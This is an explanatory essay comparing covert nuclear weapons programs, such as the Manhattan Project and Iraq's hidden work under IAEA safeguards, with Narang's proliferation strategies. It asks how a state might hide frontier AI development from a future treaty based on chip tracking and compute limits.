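# Secret state programs and programs hidden from a treaty: which would a covert AI program resemble?

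## What these programs need and who checks them

Governments have run secret nuclear weapons programs since the early 1940s. These programs have varied widely in whom they were hidden from and what right those outsiders had to inspect them.

In 1944 young women, many of them just out of high school, began work at the control panels of the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant was part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb. About 10,000 women worked the panels, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, and administrators gave them no clue to what the work was for. Several remembered coworkers who asked questions and then suddenly disappeared from their jobs. In *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, Rockwell (2007), an engineer on the project, recalled that the operators knew their product only as "some sort of catalyst" that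 would matter in the war. The town had 75,000 people and, according to the Department of Energy, appeared on no map. On August 6, 1945, when an American plane dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, the women learned what they had been making.

In November 1981 two inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear sites, visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. G. Rabot of France and V. Seleznev of the Soviet Union counted 39 fuel assemblies, one in a rack in the reactor hall and 38 under water in a reactor pool. The number matched earlier counts, and Gruemm reported for the agency in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that the inspectors had found no evidence of non-compliance. Such visits went on for years, and in December 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the agency had once more accounted for all the material it was checking in Iraq (Hansard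 1990).

Nothing suggests that these counts were wrong, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, by a former inspector, Thorne (1992), estimates that the declared buildings took up not much more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team to enter after the 1991 Gulf War, described the earlier inspections in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by an American national laboratory. He said his predecessors had gone under heavy escort to two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high surrounded the site, and Iraq carried out much of a secret weapons program behind them without the inspectors' knowledge.

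The United States and Iraq both kept a bomb program secret. The United States hid Oak Ridge from its enemies and its own citizens, but no international agreement forbade the work there. Iraq had promised never to build a bomb, so it also had to hide its work at Tuwaitha from people with a right to inspect. If states one day agree to limit the most advanced AI and one of them cheats, would its project look more like Oak Ridge or Tuwaitha, and would the difference slow it down? The answer depends first on what a bomb program needs, how outsiders check for one, and what AI development needs.

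### Why a first bomb is mainly an industrial problem

The explosive in an atomic bomb is fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form whose atoms can split in a runaway chain reaction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that getting enough of this material is the hardest step, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple.

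Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which can't be used to make a bomb. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the lighter kind of atom that can. The two are nearly identical, so a plant has to sort them repeatedly by a slight difference in weight. This sorting is called enrichment, and its product is highly enriched uranium. In an example from the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and produces 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 996 kilograms of leftovers. At that ratio, a plant must process more than six tonnes of natural uranium to produce 25 kilograms, the amount from which the IAEA considers that a state could make one bomb. In 1944 and 1945, the 1,152 machines at Y-12 produced enough uranium-235 for a single bomb.

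The other route uses a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A second plant can then extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

A state that takes either route needs big plants, specialized equipment, uranium and a trained workforce, and some enrichment methods also use a lot of electricity. These needs leave traces that outsiders can notice, called signatures, such as a building, a power line, an odd purchase, or physicists who stop turning up at their universities. For example, when Perricos's team visited the Tarmiya plant in Iraq, Iraq described it as a transformer factory. Thorne writes that the site's huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that description.

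Finished weapons are much harder to spot than the plants that make their material. The National Academies say that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them, and that instruments can detect their radiation only within about 100 meters, even when the weapons are unshielded. This is a large part of why the checks concentrate on material and the places that produce it.

### The ban and its supports

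The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep it. Every other party promises never to make one. By Baker's count, all but ten of the world's states have made that promise in the NPT or a regional treaty like it. The exceptions are the five recognized nuclear powers and five states outside these treaties. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969.

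A state that promises not to build nuclear weapons keeps the right to civil nuclear technology, including the full chain of plants that makes reactor fuel, as the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) explains. The same plants could make material for a bomb, so the state must also accept inspections.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons. A state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors then visit to measure it, compare the buildings with their plans and, at some sites, install cameras to cover the time between visits. How often they come depends on how much material is present and how quickly the state could turn it into a bomb. Gruemm, who headed the agency's safeguards department, explained how this applied to Iraq. The reactor fuel at Tuwaitha contained about 12 kilograms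 of highly enriched uranium, about half of the 25 kilograms the agency thought a bomb required, so it considered two or three visits a year sufficient. The inspectors planned to come every two weeks if France delivered enough fresh fuel to pass that threshold.

Gruemm also considered the plutonium route. The larger reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year if its core had been rearranged for the purpose. But an inspector looking into the pool would have seen the changes, and France would have noticed how much fuel Iraq was asking for. Gruemm concluded that the agency would quickly have caught either kind of diversion. He may well have been right about that reactor, but his argument did not cover a plant that Iraq never mentioned.

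Such a plant is called an undeclared facility, meaning a site that a state had a duty to report to inspectors but did not. Iraq had signed what was called a "full-scope" safeguards agreement, a name the Washington Institute considers thoroughly misleading. Inspectors could enter only declared sites and, within them, only the areas where the state had declared certain nuclear materials. According to testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA consistently rated Iraq's compliance "exemplary" before the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq's compliance was exemplary in the places the inspectors saw. In *Timeline IRAQ*, Baute (2004), who directed the agency's Iraq office, blames the assumption, shared by governments at the time, that states which had signed the treaty would keep their word and that checking their declarations was therefore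 enough.

In 1997, the agency's members adopted the Additional Protocol as a remedy. States that accept it report much more about their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards under the protocol, whereas the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That is encouraging, but undiscovered sites would not appear among the known failures.

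Export controls, the rules by which supplier states forbid or license the sale of sensitive goods, act before there is anything to inspect. A government that cannot buy a critical part must make it at home, find an inferior substitute or smuggle it in, each of which takes time and may leave traces. But many of these goods also have innocent uses. From 2002 the IAEA reviewed all contracts for exports to Iraq, looking for items that might serve a hidden program. Baute judged that even this detailed record, together with what was known of illicit purchases, fell far short of showing what was happening inside the country.

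National intelligence helps inspectors work out where to look, which they cannot easily do alone. The IAEA has no spies and depends on what governments choose to pass on. Before the first mission of 1991, Perricos had to negotiate to use a single aerial photograph of Tuwaitha to brief his team. After the mission left, reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the site. These turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium, and the next team pursued them.

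Each kind of intelligence has limits. The National Academies expect satellites to detect a purpose-built weapons bunker but not weapons stored in an ordinary warehouse, and they rate human sources, such as a defector or a technician who talks, as the surest way to find such a stock. Baute is warier of human sources because people can embellish or invent stories that nobody can check. He also found that overhead images helped in planning a visit but could not establish whether nuclear work was going on inside a building, so on his account someone still has to go and look.

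Gruemm argued in 1981 that detection deters a state only so far as the state expects penalties, such as sanctions by the United Nations Security Council, and he wondered whether those penalties were as dependable as the inspections. A state might also accept discovery and attempt breakout, which means openly or suddenly leaving a ban's limits to complete a forbidden project before others can respond. The NPT allows a party to withdraw at three months' notice. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Iraq planned roughly this kind of rush in 1990, when its scientists meant to take the reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring and build a bomb by the following April.

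A prohibition regime consists of a ban and the measures that support it (inspections, export controls, shared intelligence and penalties). These regimes vary widely in strength. The one Iraq faced in the 1980s had all of these elements on paper, but inspectors saw only a small part of one site.

### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. Developers train each system through a very long computation that adjusts billions or even trillions of numerical settings until the system performs well. The computation runs on thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers, which power, cool and connect them. Researchers design and supervise the training. They also improve the training methods, called algorithms, and a better algorithm can produce a more capable system from the same chips.

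Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often total them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

Proposals for an AI treaty tend to focus on chips, for reasons that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks as a threat to human survival, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward such AI. AI chips are expensive and specialized, their supply chain is concentrated, and a frontier project needs thousands of them. A government can therefore hope to count new chips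 as they leave the factory and track down those already sold.

The other inputs are harder for inspectors to monitor. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm. Heavy electricity use is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove there is an AI program, because factories and cities use electricity too. Few researchers have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands by the estimate of Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can interview them, but researchers take their knowledge with them when they move.

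The draft agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would need about four years to reach the prohibited level, running continuously at half their rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The coalition would search for unreported chips using supply records, intelligence, inspections of suspect sites, whistleblowers and the monitoring of power use, methods that resemble the nuclear ones. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

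Chips thus play the role in these proposals that fissile material plays in the NPT. Baker draws the same parallel and thinks checking chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection has been, at least for AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips. For that to happen, he says, engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to verify what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's secrets, and states would have to build a partial inspection system before they urgently needed a complete one.

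The parallel is weaker in other respects. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, which helps inspectors track them, while AI chips are commercial goods that companies buy in bulk for lawful work. More seriously, better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given system, so a limit that is strict when states sign it may be loose a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why their draft restricts research as well as hardware. Restrictions on research are probably harder to police, because inspectors would have to find out what people are thinking about rather than what a building contains.

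As of October 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI development is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. A government that secretly trained a frontier system today would break no such treaty, just as the United States broke none with its secret work at Oak Ridge.

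## The difference between a state secret and a hidden violation

The secret work the United States did at Oak Ridge broke no agreement, but Iraq could not have announced its weapons work at Tuwaitha without admitting that it had broken one. This is roughly the difference between state secrecy and concealment from a treaty regime, but classifying less obvious cases requires exact definitions of both terms.

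In state secrecy, a state hides a program from its rivals and its own public, but the program breaks no international ban and the state can direct its own economy to support it. In concealment from a regime, an international agreement forbids the program, and the state hides it from the bodies and states that check compliance. The two can be compared on five questions.

| Question | State secrecy (the Manhattan Project) | Concealment from a regime (Iraq in the 1980s) |
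|---|---|---|
| Does an international agreement forbid the program? | No | Yes |
| Does any outside body have a right to inspect? | No | Yes, at some sites at least |
| Do outsiders control key inputs? | No, or they are willing to sell | Yes, and they would refuse if they knew the purpose |
| What follows discovery? | Rivals may copy the program, speed up their own or attack | Inspectors, suppliers and other governments have grounds to act, and someone may attack |
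| Can the state mobilize its economy for the program? | Yes | Only as far as outsiders will not notice |

A program violates an agreement only if that agreement binds the state while the work is going on. Foreign disapproval does not make the program a violation, and neither does a treaty the state has not joined. Work already under way in a laboratory can therefore become a violation on the day the government joins a treaty that forbids it.

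Even a narrow right to inspect constrains a hidden program. Iraq had to keep its weapons work out of the buildings that inspectors visited and have a harmless explanation ready for the other buildings. The managers of Oak Ridge could lay out their plants without considering foreign inspectors.

Most bomb programs have bought something abroad, so the key question about inputs is whether sellers would refuse to supply them. In Shellenberger's interview *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says that strict export-control lists now make it hard to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which separate it by spinning it at high speed. He adds that Iraq tried many enrichment methods in the 1980s and had little success.

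Discovery can endanger a secret program whether or not a treaty bans it. In 1943, before any treaty on nuclear weapons existed, Norwegian commandos and then American bombers attacked the plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research. But those attackers were already at war with Germany. When a state breaks a ban, countries at peace with it, including some that sell it equipment, also have grounds to act.

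A state mobilizes when it directs money, labor, factories and materials to one purpose on a national scale. It may be unable to do so because it is poor or because it cannot risk letting anyone see what it is building. The two definitions are therefore not exact opposites. Some real programs meet neither, because no treaty forbids them and the state running them cannot mobilize for them.

### What a state can hide

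A state can hide a program's existence, purpose, location or progress, and it can lose one of these secrets while keeping others. The United States hid all four for the Manhattan Project from most Americans until August 6, 1945. That day, a White House press release revealed the project and the bomb together, as Wellerstein recounts in *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy. Soviet spies had known of the project for some time, but this did not stop it.

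Officials also hid parts of the Manhattan Project from its own scientists. Henry Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote its first official history, worked on several research projects whose groups had orders not to communicate with each other. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, he joked that he could not legally talk to himself. The government published his history within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the project's existence, purpose and main locations were public, but much of the engineering stayed secret.

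Iraq, by contrast, had to hide what some of the buildings at Tuwaitha were for. It could not hide that the site existed or where it was, and much of the work there was lawful.

South Africa's program shows how much a state can keep secret after others suspect it. The United States suspected in the 1980s that South Africa was working on a bomb, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about Narang's research. In 1981 Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister, told American leaders that his country had expanding nuclear "capacities". Washington still had little concrete information about the program, and South Africa was good at hiding what its enrichment plant could do. South Africa completed its weapons, dismantled them and announced in 1993 that they had existed.

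South Africa could tolerate suspicion partly because no treaty gave inspectors a right to enter that plant. Suspicion alone is enough to harm a state under a ban. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to see a suspect site. Suppliers can refuse a sale without proving anything, and a hostile neighbor may attack before inspectors or suppliers act. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger reactor at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had found no violation. Narang told Shellenberger that Israel's policy has essentially been to allow no reactors in the region.

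A violator therefore has to hide the existence of its program before anything else, whereas a state with an ordinary secret can let its program become known and still protect what its rivals most want, the knowledge of how to do the same thing.

A state whose secret program breaks no treaty can also choose when to reveal it. A report on selective disclosure from CSBA, an American defense think tank, treats decisions about what to reveal or conceal, and when, as an important part of competition between great powers. It notes that China and Russia have disclosed information about advanced capabilities to influence the United States and its allies. A state violating a treaty cannot use a half-finished program to impress anyone unless it is ready to face the penalties.

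### Narang's four strategies

Narang studied how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most scholarship on the spread of these weapons examines why states want them. He introduced four strategies for doing so in the article *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) and developed them in the book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). By his count, at least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded.

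| Strategy | What the state does | States that Narang places here |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds a bomb as quickly as it can | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India |
| Hiding | Tries to build a bomb before anyone discovers the program | Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran, Taiwan, South Korea, South Africa |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds a bomb while a major power protects it or looks away | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
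| Hedging | Develops the ability to build a bomb and stops short of building one | Argentina, Brazil, Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, India in an earlier period |

Narang's theory predicts a state's strategy from a sequence of yes-or-no questions, which Shaw (2022) lays out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of his book. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it doesn't, Narang expects "technical hedging", in which the state develops useful technology but puts off building a weapon indefinitely, as Argentina and Brazil did. If it does, the next question is whether a great power has formally promised to defend it. A state with such a promise becomes an "insurance hedger", which shortens the time it would need to build a bomb in case the promise fails. Narang's main example is Japan.

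A threatened state without a protector still needs agreement at home to build the bomb. If its politicians and public are divided, it becomes a "hard hedger" and waits just short of building it. Switzer's (2024) review, *Seeking The Bomb*, gives Sweden and Switzerland as the prime examples. Both faced the Soviet Union without allies and pursued the bomb until the late 1960s. Narang concludes that their own ambivalence held them back, rather than technical trouble or foreign interference.

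Once a state has that agreement, its strategy depends on who could stop it. A state can sprint if it is too large or too advanced for military or economic pressure to stop. A more vulnerable state can build under a major power's shelter if that power needs the state for something else. The rest have to hide, expecting what Narang calls "a violent fate if discovered". Switzer reports that ten states have tried hiding and only South Africa succeeded.

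Narang assigns a strategy to a state at a given time, so some states appear under two strategies. India was a hard hedger before it became a sprinter. South Korea once ran a hidden program and now counts as a hedger. The book classes Iran as a hider, but Narang told MIT that hedging is prominent there too. He credited the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program with moving the country back from hiding to hard hedging, which few instruments have done.

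Some of the placements are open to dispute. In a review of *Seeking the Bomb* for *CISS Insight*, a journal published in Pakistan, Khan rejects the idea that Pakistan had shelter. The United States stopped economic and military aid to Pakistan in 1979. Canada cut off supplies to a Pakistani power reactor that was under safeguards, and France, under American pressure, withheld a reprocessing plant it had agreed to sell.

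Narang's case rests on what happened after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and Washington needed Pakistan's help. He told Shellenberger that by the late 1980s Pakistan had the components of a bomb but left them unassembled, and that the Reagan administration certified every year that Pakistan had no weapon. Khan replies that Washington simply doubted Pakistan could finish, and planned to resume the pressure after the Afghan war. Washington imposed new sanctions in 1990. The two accounts agree on most of the events, which fit a program that was sheltered for about a decade, but not before or after. It is harder to settle whether Pakistan needed the shelter, and Khan thinks it would have built the bomb regardless.

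Switzer questions the theory itself. He points out that states usually want the bomb because they feel threatened, so a sequence that begins with threats is partly circular. He also thinks that a state's belief in its protector matters more than a signed promise. He concludes that the theory is a rule of thumb rather than a statistically testable model. MIT reports that the theory classifies more than 85 percent of historical cases correctly, but Narang developed it by studying those cases, so the figure measures how well it fits cases he already knew.

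### Why sprinters keep secrets and some hiders break no treaty

A sprinter can still keep its program secret. The United States is on the list of sprinters, and it did not tell even the operators at Y-12 what their work was for. Switzer and Khan both describe sprinting as open, but that can only mean that sprinters do not hold back for fear that someone will stop them.

Khan writes that a hider puts secrecy ahead of speed because it fears being stopped. Most secret programs have to choose between the two at some point, for example when a larger plant would finish sooner but be easier to see. The managers of the Manhattan Project wanted secrecy, but they did not build a smaller plant to get it.

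A state can also hide a weapons program without violating a treaty. South Africa built its weapons in the 1980s and joined the NPT only in 1991. It hid them because the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed its having the bomb and were strong enough to cause it trouble. The sheltered states also differed in whether the treaty bound them. Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, whereas North Korea worked toward a bomb while it was still a party.

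Narang isn't mistaken in any of this. A treaty matters in his theory through its effects, since pressure against the spread of nuclear weapons is one of the things that make a state vulnerable. But his sequence doesn't include the question of whether an agreement forbids the program.

His categories therefore only partly match state secrecy and concealment from a regime. Sprinting comes closest to state secrecy. All six sprinters were either recognized nuclear powers under the NPT or outside it, and a state that nobody can stop is usually free to mobilize. Hiding is broader than concealment from a regime, because it includes states that had made no commitments but feared an attack or sanctions.

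The distinction mostly doesn't apply to hedging. The NPT permits the full chain of fuel plants, so a state can come close to a bomb without doing anything forbidden. Narang says that Japan controls that whole chain and that by common lore it could build a weapon in three to six months, although "no one really knows". Japan can operate those plants in front of inspectors.

### Why "wartime" is the wrong label

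War alone does not explain the Manhattan Project, so sorting secret programs into wartime and peacetime ones would leave out industrial capacity. Britain had been at war longer than the United States, and its MAUD committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. But only the United States had the capacity for the huge industrial projects needed to produce the material. Pearce (2023) writes that Britain did not have the money for them.

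War did affect the American decision, which in Pearce's account stalled until the United States entered the war at the end of 1941. Churchill then had the committee's conclusions shared with leading American scientists, and within weeks Roosevelt approved what became the Manhattan Project. The country was soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

Iraq is harder to fit to the label. It was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, during much of its work on enrichment, but the war did not free it from inspectors or give it suppliers who would knowingly sell to a bomb program. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did most of the work on its first bomb in peacetime, after 1945.

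Freedom to mobilize was important in all these cases. A state has this freedom if it has the resources for a program and can use them on a large scale without worrying that outsiders will notice and intervene. War makes this freedom easier to get, because a government at war can direct workers and materials, spend without much debate and tell people not to ask questions. But a government can also have it in peacetime, and war does little to help a state that is too poor or has inspectors to avoid.

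### Two types or a scale

Few programs fit either type in the first table exactly, and state secrecy and concealment from a treaty regime are arguably two ends of a scale. A state would worry little more about a ban that nobody checks than about foreign disapproval. A state that has signed no treaty may still behave much like a violator if it fears an air strike.

The objection is right that most of the five questions are matters of degree. Inspections can be more or less intrusive, suppliers more or less strict, and penalties more or less likely. Whether an agreement forbids the program is closer to a yes-or-no question, since a state has either joined a treaty or not, though governments can still argue over what the treaty covers.

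However, a single scale would hide important differences, because the answers aren't always correlated. Suppose that one state has no inspectors to fear but cannot buy essential parts. It has to make or smuggle them, and can then build as large a plant as it likes. Another state makes all its own parts but must keep its buildings small or disguised because inspectors can go anywhere. Both would sit near the middle of the scale, yet they would lose time for different reasons, and a foreign government would need different tools to slow each one down.

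Ignoring this distinction can also lead to misleading estimates of how fast a state could build a bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years, but anyone who applies that figure to another determined state assumes that it could build uranium enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge.

A program's legal status, inspectors' right to enter, and suppliers' willingness to sell can all change while the program is under way, but they need not change together. When North Korea left the NPT in 2003, the treaty no longer forbade its program and inspectors lost their right under the treaty to enter, but foreign suppliers were no more willing to sell.

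## The American and early Soviet bombs: secret programs with first claim on the economy

The Manhattan Project and the Soviet program that followed it are the clearest examples of state secrecy. Each had first claim on its country's workers and materials. The United States was rich and at war, while the Soviet Union did most of its work in peacetime, after the war had ruined the country.

### First place in the factories

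By 1942 American factories had more military orders than they could fill. The War Production Board, the federal agency in charge of industrial output, ranked programs by urgency and required manufacturers to schedule orders by that ranking. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the atomic project, explained in an official history how it dealt with this system.

In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a report that recommended the highest priority for the most promising plants. But a top rating would have drawn attention to the bomb project, so in late July the project got AA-3, the usual rating for war construction that year. Higher ratings were for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and high-octane gasoline.

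The AA-3 rating hid the project well but was often too low to get scarce equipment. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project that September, asked for an exception. From September 26 his officers could give AAA, the highest rating, to any item they could not otherwise get in time. The Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA order, but that would have given away the secret, so it let one Army officer in Washington approve the project's orders and report them within a day. According to the District, no other program had such an arrangement.

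Early in 1943 the project wanted $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric, but about 80 percent of the company's orders already had the AA-1 rating, so the officers raised the project's order to AAA. Over five months in 1944 and 1945, the project accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA orders in the country. Its general rating rose only when the ratings of other construction projects did.

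If a high rating was not enough, the Board could order a factory to make one customer's goods before anyone else's. The District considered itself the largest beneficiary of these directives in the war effort, and about 1,200 of them went to steel mills and foundries alone. In the summer of 1944, a plant owned by the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers fell behind on blowers for K-25, one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, so the Board ordered the transfer of about 300 machinists from the company's main works.

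The project also used plants and tools that already existed. Early in 1944 Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, needed 70 machine tools, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The officers learned that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts. They stationed a man inside to stop other agencies from taking its tools first, kept Army trucks ready, and got all 70. On another occasion they diverted a piece of manufacturing equipment intended for the Soviet Union, which agreed to wait for a replacement.

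Private companies did most of the building and ran the main plants. DuPont built and ran Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, while Tennessee Eastman ran Y-12 and Union Carbide ran K-25. These companies had experience with large plants and brought their own managers and suppliers.

### Silver, land and workers

Copper was harder to get than most goods, because taking enough of it would have interfered with the production of artillery shells. Y-12 separated uranium with huge electromagnets, whose coils needed thousands of tons of conductive metal. Silver conducts electricity even better than copper, and the Treasury had a great deal of it in its vaults. The Army first asked to borrow about 6,000 tons, and the loan rose to about 14,700 tons as the plant grew.

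Groves approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site on September 19, 1942, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the site's area as about 59,000 acres. Roughly a thousand families had to leave. The government used its legal power to take private land for public use, so owners could argue over the price but had little hope of staying. Planners first expected the town to house about 13,000 people. By the summer of 1943 they expected as many as 45,000, and far more than that eventually came.

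Workers were scarce too. The volume on personnel in the Manhattan District history describes a system, first used for the project, under which the federal employment service sent applicants to the project before offering them any other job. When electricians ran short, other companies lent theirs for 90 days. The War Manpower Commission made companies release machinists and toolmakers, even when they had urgent war work of their own and protested. Anyone who left the project while it still needed them might be unable to take another job for 60 days.

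*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports an average monthly turnover of 20 percent among construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. Workers gave illness, poor working conditions and family trouble among their reasons for leaving. The project could keep replacing them because it had priority for labor. The Manhattan District admits that it met some scientists' salary demands that it thought excessive, because the project could not succeed without these scientists.

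### Money without a hearing

On December 16, 1942, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw American wartime research, wrote to Roosevelt that building the bomb would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes his warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that a committee would dismiss the atomic bomb as science fiction. He asked for money that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion.

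Early funding for the American bomb came from money Roosevelt already controlled. The administration later told a few members of Congress about the project, and they got further requests approved and kept their colleagues quiet. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes one of those colleagues, Representative Albert Engel, who threatened to raise the matter on the House floor before he relented. Officials turned Senator Harry Truman away when he tried to audit the project, but he still learned enough about its purpose to leak it to a constituent.

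The final cost was about five times Bush's estimate, but no public dispute interrupted the work as the cost rose. Wellerstein counts this lack of dispute among the harms of the secrecy, because almost nobody outside the project could question its budget or aims. It helped the managers, who could keep buying without having to win a vote in public.

### How large the project was

Published totals for the project's cost differ mainly because they end on different dates. Stan Norris took monthly figures from an official history and posted them beneath Wellerstein's article on the workforce. They add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but that seems to be the total through the end of 1946.

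Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending by the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge took 63 percent of this, Hanford 21 percent and Los Alamos 4 percent, so most of the money paid for making the bomb's explosive and very little for designing the bomb.

The project was enormous, but the American economy could bear it. Wellerstein puts its cost at a little under 1 percent of what the country spent on the war. The B-29 bomber program cost more, about $3 billion according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

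Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because so many workers left and others replaced them, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. His estimate assumes a steady rate of turnover, so it is best treated as roughly half a million.

Oak Ridge used at most about 1 percent of the electricity generated in the United States in 1945. The best-known figure, nearly one-seventh, is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the District under Groves, gave it in his 1987 autobiography. *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* notes that several editions of an official history repeated it, and Atomic Archive repeats it as well. According to *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, an article that checks the claim against the records, the site's lines could deliver at most 310 megawatts by mid-1945. The country generated about 270 billion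 kilowatt-hours that year, an average of roughly 31,000 megawatts.

One percent of the national supply was still a great deal of power for a single site. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, managed 12 large generating projects during the war. Y-12 National Security Complex's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge* describes Oak Ridge as by far its largest customer. At Hanford, the War Production Board ordered the regional power agency to supply the plant first in any emergency, regardless of what the agency had promised other customers.

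### Why Germany and Japan did not find out

Anyone who lived nearby could see the plants, so most of the secrecy concerned what they were for. Groves kept that purpose secret through compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what their own work requires. The Y-12 operators who knew their product only as a kind of catalyst were typical. The government even postponed union elections at the plants because the hearings would have revealed classified information.

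In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship also helped by asking newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. Compliance was voluntary, and most editors cooperated, but some stories got through. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article by John Raper, who had come across Los Alamos on vacation. He described a forbidden town in New Mexico and named its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

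Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have made use of such leaks. Oak Ridge and Hanford were far beyond the range of German reconnaissance aircraft, and there were no satellites. Wellerstein thinks the secrecy gets too much credit, since the Axis powers had almost no working intelligence network inside the United States and missed several prominent leaks. They also had little use for what they might have learned. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), Germany was hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

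No foreign official had a right to enter the sites either. The Army could fence off 59,000 acres and refuse to explain why, and no other government had grounds to complain.

The Soviet Union found out about the American bomb program despite its secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, also separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb.

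Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after codebreakers had read wartime Soviet cables. The project's secrecy thus worked better against Congress than against Soviet intelligence.

### What secrecy cost the project

Secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project in several ways, although none of them forced it to build on a smaller scale.

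Procurement caused some of the trouble. In 1944 Thordarson Electric, a Chicago manufacturer, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project, and each customer insisted that its job was the most important in the war. The federal office that supervised Thordarson knew nothing about these orders. According to the Manhattan District, the company was thoroughly confused until officers from Washington took over its schedule, which they controlled for about a year.

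The following winter a cold spell caused a shortage of natural gas, and the government ranked factories to decide which would lose their supply. Officials ranked several of the project's suppliers too low because they did not know what those factories were making. The Army had to find these suppliers quickly and get their rankings raised. When the government stopped nonessential rail traffic in the East, officers had to get the project's freight cars exempted one shipment at a time. They recorded no delays from the stoppages.

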